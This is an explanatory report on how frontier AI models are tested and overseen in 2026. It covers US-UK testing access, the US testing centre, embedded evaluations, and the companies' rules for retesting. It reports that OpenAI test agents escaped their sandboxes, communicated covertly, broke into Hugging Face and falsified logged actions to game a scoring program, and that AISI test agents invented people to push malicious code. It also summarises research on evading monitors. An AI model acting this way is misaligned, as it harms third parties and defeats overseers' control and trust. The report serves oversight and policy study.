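On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official explained the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

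Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a set of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, acknowledged that it did not have access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly before publication.

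After the launch on 22 September, UK AISI could have examined those three models as a customer. It would not necessarily have had versions without safeguards, and any warning would have come too late to affect the release. It did not have even customer access to Mythos 5.1. The terms of the June ban on foreign users would also have shut out British testers.

The stated aim has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software might find them in American government systems, and even an ally's testers could then learn of them first. But the claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with the joint tests the two institutes ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems in 2024 and 2025. Testing at the same time also keeps one review from delaying the other. If the American review came first and took up to 30 days, it could use up the few weeks that outside testers usually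 get, and UK AISI might have no time left unless the company postponed the launch.

A second government tester is useful because competent testers can disagree, as Irregular and UK AISI did about GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets. If one government controls who tests first and does not publish its findings, an error could go unnoticed until after release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters carried the story in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the companies did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier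 in September.

The change seems to have taken effect. In November UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will have privileged access. That access depends on the companies' consent and, as the September request showed, on the US government's.

### Who directs CAISI

While the dispute over Britain was ending, the White House was taking closer control of the American testing centre, by then named CAISSI. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier,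 Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

Cairncross's office had made the request about British access. The June order lists him among the officials the NSA director consults about covered models, and under the new arrangement he would also oversee some of the people who test those models.

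On 8 November the Associated Press published a fuller account, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

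The centre was never independent of politicians, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and had rewritten its agreements with developers to follow the commerce secretary's instructions. A move to the White House would bring the testers closer to the officials who decide on releases. That could help a worrying result reach someone able to act on it within days, which might be necessary. It would also make it easier for an official who wants a model released or held back to pressure the people who test it.

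The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publication would be a partial protection because it would let outsiders catch inconsistent scores, as readers of the 2024 joint reports could, and compare a retest with the original. An unpublished evaluation may still be just as careful as those reports.

The centre also has few resources for repeated testing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has lost staff. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll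 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats, including whether models can escape the closed environments in which developers run them. A few days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which was stricter than the voluntary safety pact he had announced in September. The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies comply with the pact.

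The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied in a statement that Trump had formally established the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

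## The incidents of summer 2026, and evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no test scheduled around a release would have covered it. METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Later in July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people. After the two incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

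### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep it off the internet and out of contact with the others. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service, and they found ways to use that service to exchange messages and get online.

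OpenAI had several warnings. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Heavy use by the agents brought down the software service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

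The agents were back online a day later:

- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
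- **19 July:** Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced its involvement.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

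Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass a test that was partly impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, though this could not raise their scores.

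METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and had expected OpenAI to notice serious misbehaviour. The day after METR published its report, OpenAI's staff did notice serious misbehaviour, but they let the test continue. METR could not have foreseen this by testing the model, because the failure was in how OpenAI supervised its own tests.

OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved them using lessons from the incident, so the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. A capability test without such protections is therefore more dangerous than ordinary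 use.

OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These rules apply even to a prototype that no customer will use, whereas a pre-release test does not.

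### The incident in UK AISI's own test

On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Agents in a hacking exercise had been acting on the live internet since 25 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

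| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not give a reliable rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

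AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a real attacker would, and had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The conditions of a test can therefore become outdated, as its results can. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, so that agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going outside its limits. This only partly explains their behaviour, because some agents also went outside the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

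AISI has since begun adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff must now justify internet access each time. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but METR's list of updates up to early November does not include such a review.

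Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only when it was gathering material for METR and noticed that its earlier search had missed a set of records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Axios reports that Meta disclosed a comparable case.

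### The first assessments inside companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare this with inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. They argue that outsiders cannot easily judge a company's internal safeguards from a copy, which would soon be out of date because the company keeps changing its models' tools, permissions and working environments.

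METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in early 2026. It carried out two more at OpenAI that summer with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

| | Anthropic's monitoring | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | Three | Two |
| Time | Three weeks, ending by late March | Six days in three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
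| What they could see | Some of the monitoring and security systems, with staff on hand to answer questions | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, documents, and about a dozen staff |
| What they could not see or did not cover | The rest of the systems | The main model itself, live infrastructure data, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs | The expanded monitoring system that OpenAI was then introducing |
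| Full report | 26 pages, for Anthropic, with a redacted version for some METR staff | Published, with redactions | 61 pages, for OpenAI |

At Anthropic, METR's David Rein looked for ways a misaligned AI agent could get past the company's monitoring. METR (2026) reported that he found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day. Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but would miss others.

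Much of Rein's confidence depended on the models' ignorance of how the monitoring worked. He asked them to distinguish good ideas for evading it from bad ones, and the best model was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90 percent on a small sample of the same questions. Rein expected that misaligned models could get away with serious attacks if they always had the relevant code in front of them or had trained on all of it. His finding would need checking again as soon as models learned more about Anthropic's systems, whether or not Anthropic released those models.

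OpenAI planned the Hugging Face investigation as a single two-day visit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set. Until their third visit, the investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

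They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. About 7 percent of the records they assessed contained actions that the agents had falsified, always on a small scale. Such falsification is a problem for any evaluator who relies on a company's logs, even with full access to them.

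Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The missed warnings in May were outside the scope, so the investigation could show how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them sooner.

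The records were so long that the three investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The other assessment at OpenAI began on the day the company disclosed the incident. It found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI later told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

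### What the companies promised and what they have done

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Charnock and colleagues record general support, but no commitment, from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

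On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its findings. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

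The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

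In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed about the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that more caution was due, and thought those models might already have crossed it. METR published the review nearly four months after 15 July.

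OpenAI does not appear to have announced a continuing arrangement. Both of its embedded assessments took place before Altman's promise, and each had a fixed end.

### The case for continuous assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in September, proposes that evaluators stay in the company permanently. At first, they would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned at every stage from training onwards. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

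Continuous access would largely remove the need to decide in advance which changes call for a new test. Evaluators could follow a change as it happened and check whether a repair worked. A serious incident or major change would still lead to a separate investigation. If a company could not yet provide continuous access, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular visits, with extra ones after such events, but only as a temporary measure.

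The proposal would also give evaluators the same access as employees doing similar work and require the company to explain any refusal. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. One senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious problems that remained unresolved would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that failed. The proposal would not give evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release.

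Companies already worry about trade secrets, and they worry more when evaluators work in their offices and may overhear plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor, just as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Keeping evaluators on site may even be safer than giving them remote access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

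A different objection is that the evaluators would keep too much secret. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for conventional auditing. An auditor checks claims against an accepted standard, and companies do not yet make claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop such standards instead of relying on a few people's private judgment. She was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Her objection became stronger six weeks later, when Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's report.

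The companies would also take on legal risk. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report about a data breach, and a court could likewise order an AI company to hand over evaluators' findings. As long as the assessments are voluntary, a less careful competitor can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Permanent evaluators would cost more than a short test, and few organisations have people qualified for the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, for an investigation that included six days on site. That is probably small compared with the cost of an incident like OpenAI's, which held up its most advanced training for weeks. The shortage of people may be harder to solve, since evaluators who move into one company have less time to test other companies' models. METR has grown quickly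 and secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

The sharpest criticism concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

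Anthropic's standard is looser. The company wants evaluators who own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but it does not appear to rule out friendships. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since it takes no payment for its assessments. The terms announced in October, a month after Gyges wrote, also removed Anthropic's veto, but access still depends on Anthropic's consent. Amodei therefore overstates the arrangement when he compares it to banking supervision, because bank examiners can impose penalties and the bank cannot dismiss them.

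Several evaluators would reduce dependence on METR, provided they can compare their results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An investigation that depends on conversations with staff and on one expert's judgment is hard for others to repeat.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

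On 14 August Anthropic published one of the risk reports its safety framework requires, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

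On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was not an embedded assessment. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered deeper access. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but did not do so or remove anything from the review.

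Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A conclusion that depends on limited ability weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic lists the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The review covered the situation in July, and by the time METR published it, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

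Anthropic had also left examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

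## What the companies' own policies say about repeating tests

Anthropic publishes risk reports like the one METR reviewed because its safety framework requires them. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, when it tests and what it does with the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had such a policy by late 2025. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had numerical rules for when to repeat tests, based on how much training had increased or whether a few months had passed. Under their current frameworks, the companies mostly use their own judgment to decide whether a model has changed enough to test again.

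### Effective compute and the first fixed intervals

The early rules relied on effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power a company puts into training with improvements in how efficiently its methods use that power. If a company trains a new model with three times as much computing power as the last one, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this example in a footnote to illustrate a year of ordinary progress.

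Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of improvements to a trained model. OpenAI (2023) planned to test at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

At the pace in Anthropic's example, the three compute rules would have led to tests at quite different intervals. The last column shows what would happen if progress were twice as fast, which means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9).

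| Increase that calls for a test | Interval at 9-fold growth a year | Interval at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Tests become more frequent under a compute rule when progress speeds up, even if nobody rewrites the policy. But effective compute measures only training. It stays the same when a company gives a finished model a browser or a larger budget for each task, even though UK AISI's experiments showed that a larger budget alone can greatly improve hacking results. A time limit between tests can catch such changes.

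The intervals also depended on testers knowing their safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the dangerous level when the next test came due at fourfold growth. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Without a reliable margin, nobody could know whether a fourfold interval was short enough.

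### Anthropic: from regular tests to regular reports

In October 2024 Anthropic extended its three-month limit to six months. It had just finished a round of tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a fair point, since a rushed test can miss an ability, but the change also let a model gain tools and fine-tuning for twice as long before a full assessment.

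By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. The requirement depended on a jump in ability, not on the date. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

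Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the fixed intervals for tests. The current version, effective since 8 July 2026, requires it to publish:

- a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports
- a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public
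- a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

In a risk report, unlike a system card, Anthropic also has to explain how its safeguards affect the danger and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Publishing a report every three to six months gives staff time for this, but some changes to the models can go unreported for months. A report may describe the models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that cut-off could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, 30 days after 15 July, the date METR used when it judged the risk from the company's models.

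A new report also doesn't have to involve a new test. Anthropic's policy requires the company to include test results for each model, but it doesn't limit how old those results can be, and it allows the company to analyse similar models together.

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of competition. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. It had also come to see detailed lists of future safeguards as too rigid.

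The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and called flexibility its fundamental design principle. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted that Anthropic does not treat the goals in its new safety roadmap as hard commitments either. The criticism has some merit when applied to retesting. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had met a three-month deadline, and Anthropic admitted to missing one by three days. They can still check the six-month deadline for reports, but they have no comparable way to check a decision that a model is not "significantly" more capable.

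### OpenAI: new tests when the old reports no longer apply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not use training compute to decide when to repeat tests. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. This is a good reason to stop relying on compute, because a rule that requires new tests only when training doubles will miss a jump in ability that needs little training. OpenAI chose automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, supported by occasional "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming.

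The framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change to an existing model's use, such as major new features or the release of its weights, that makes earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
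- an update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in ability.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI lists agents and new features as reasons to test again. Its rule for updates is weaker because it depends on whether an update increased capability by an unexpectedly large amount, and someone has to measure the update to find that out. METR ran into the same problem when it tried to say how long its conclusions about GPT-5 would last. OpenAI's automated tests could measure the increase, but the framework requires them only for releases it already covers.

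In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can reject its recommendations on releases, although a board committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 online commentary, praised the clearer structure but concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. The triggers for new tests have a similar weakness, since OpenAI does not say how to measure "reasonably applicable" or "unexpectedly significant".

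OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and because there was early evidence that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached it. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement.

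OpenAI also has a separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework commits OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI has accepted clearer triggers for legal purposes than it set in its own safety policy.

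### Google DeepMind: a full assessment, then checks for substantial change

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company must fully assess a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. It may make an exception for low-risk releases, for example to a small number of trusted testers. For a later version, it requires another full assessment only if two conditions hold:

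1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google DeepMind believes the improvement could materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

Staff typically check these conditions by comparing versions of the model after each round of post-training, the further training that follows the main run. They look at general benchmark scores and features such as the model's size, and may run short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. This partly avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule, because staff check for an improvement whether or not they expected one. They could still miss a narrow but dangerous skill that doesn't show up in general scores, especially if they skip the short tests.

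Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several versions old. This makes it harder for a series of small improvements to add up to a dangerous one unnoticed. All versions that get their basic abilities from the same original training run count as the same model, whatever their product names, but Google DeepMind still has to check the new ones.

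Google DeepMind's framework no longer has the sixfold rule or the three-month limit from 2024, and the list of changes for the current version includes no reason for dropping them. The company describes its overall approach as based on "early and evolving research". It still keeps a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" below its most serious danger levels, to warn staff if a model might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. It may test more often if progress makes the margin too small.

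According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the April 2026 update also added lower thresholds so that the company starts assessing and reducing some risks earlier. One of these thresholds applies to models that are good at evading oversight and recognising their circumstances. Google DeepMind promises to reassess the risk of misalignment in these models "periodically" but does not state an interval.

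### One model under the three policies

Larch is an imaginary model, the most capable its developer has made. The developer tests Larch in January and releases it as a chat assistant. In April it connects Larch to a browser and a terminal without changing the weights. In July it trains Larch further and releases the new version under the same name.

| Event | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | Google DeepMind's policy |
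|---|---|---|---|
| January: first release | Risk analysis, if Larch is significantly more capable than models already analysed | Automated tests, with deeper ones if the advisory group wants them | Full assessment |
| April: browser and terminal | No separate test; Larch appears in the next regular report | New tests if the old reports no longer reasonably apply, or if the agent substantially advances the frontier | No clear trigger |
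| July: further training | New analysis if Larch is now significantly more capable | New tests if the increase in ability is unexpectedly significant | A quick check, and a full assessment if both conditions hold |

Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required a full assessment in April because three months had passed, and its 2024 policy would have required one in July, whether or not staff thought the browser mattered. Under the current policy, Anthropic could reach the end of July without running another test unless it judged the new version significantly more capable. If its last report had relied on keeping Larch off the internet, the company would have to disclose the April change, usually in the next report, and try to ensure that the change did not significantly increase the risk.

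OpenAI would have the strongest obligation in April, because a browser and a terminal are clearly significant new features. Its record with ChatGPT agent suggests it would run new tests, although that product also had a new underlying model. A closer comparison is September 2026, when OpenAI introduced always-on agents that used the existing GPT-6 Astra model and added an appendix to that model's system card.

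It is unclear whether Google DeepMind would count Larch with a browser as a new version, because the company ties its checks to rounds of training and there was none in April. But it also aims to test models with the software and computing budget that later systems will probably use. If staff gave Larch a terminal in January, the results could still apply in April. ARC Evals took this approach with GPT-4 by having a researcher stand in for the browser.

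Even if read strictly, these policies could leave out much of the danger that the April change creates. The frameworks cover severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a web page tricked Larch into forwarding someone's emails, the harm would be far below that level. OpenAI deals with lesser harms under other policies, so it might test for prompt injection anyway, but this framework would not require it.

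### Whether outsiders have to take part

None of the three policies generally requires an outside test before release. Charnock and colleagues compare the policies' wording. Anthropic promises evaluations by its own staff and by outsiders "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for external evaluations. OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and only if it has decided that a release warrants deeper testing.

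Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. In other cases, Anthropic may invite a review, but the policy would allow it to publish its next report without one like METR's.

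The outside reviewers read Anthropic's report rather than test the model. They receive a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its models are safe.

None of the companies promises that an outside tester of one version will receive the next. Larch's developer could let UK AISI or METR examine the model in January, withhold the tools in April and the new weights in July until customers got them, and still comply with its own policy.

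### Relying on another version's tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, it relied mostly on safety results for the standard GPT-5.5, because the two are the same underlying model. OpenAI's 2025 framework supports this only in part. It lets the company reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. But it also describes testing a model's abilities at the "highest-capability tier of system settings", and by that standard OpenAI should test Pro first. A good result for Pro would be reassuring about the standard version, but a good result for the standard version is less reassuring about Pro, which scored higher in biology.

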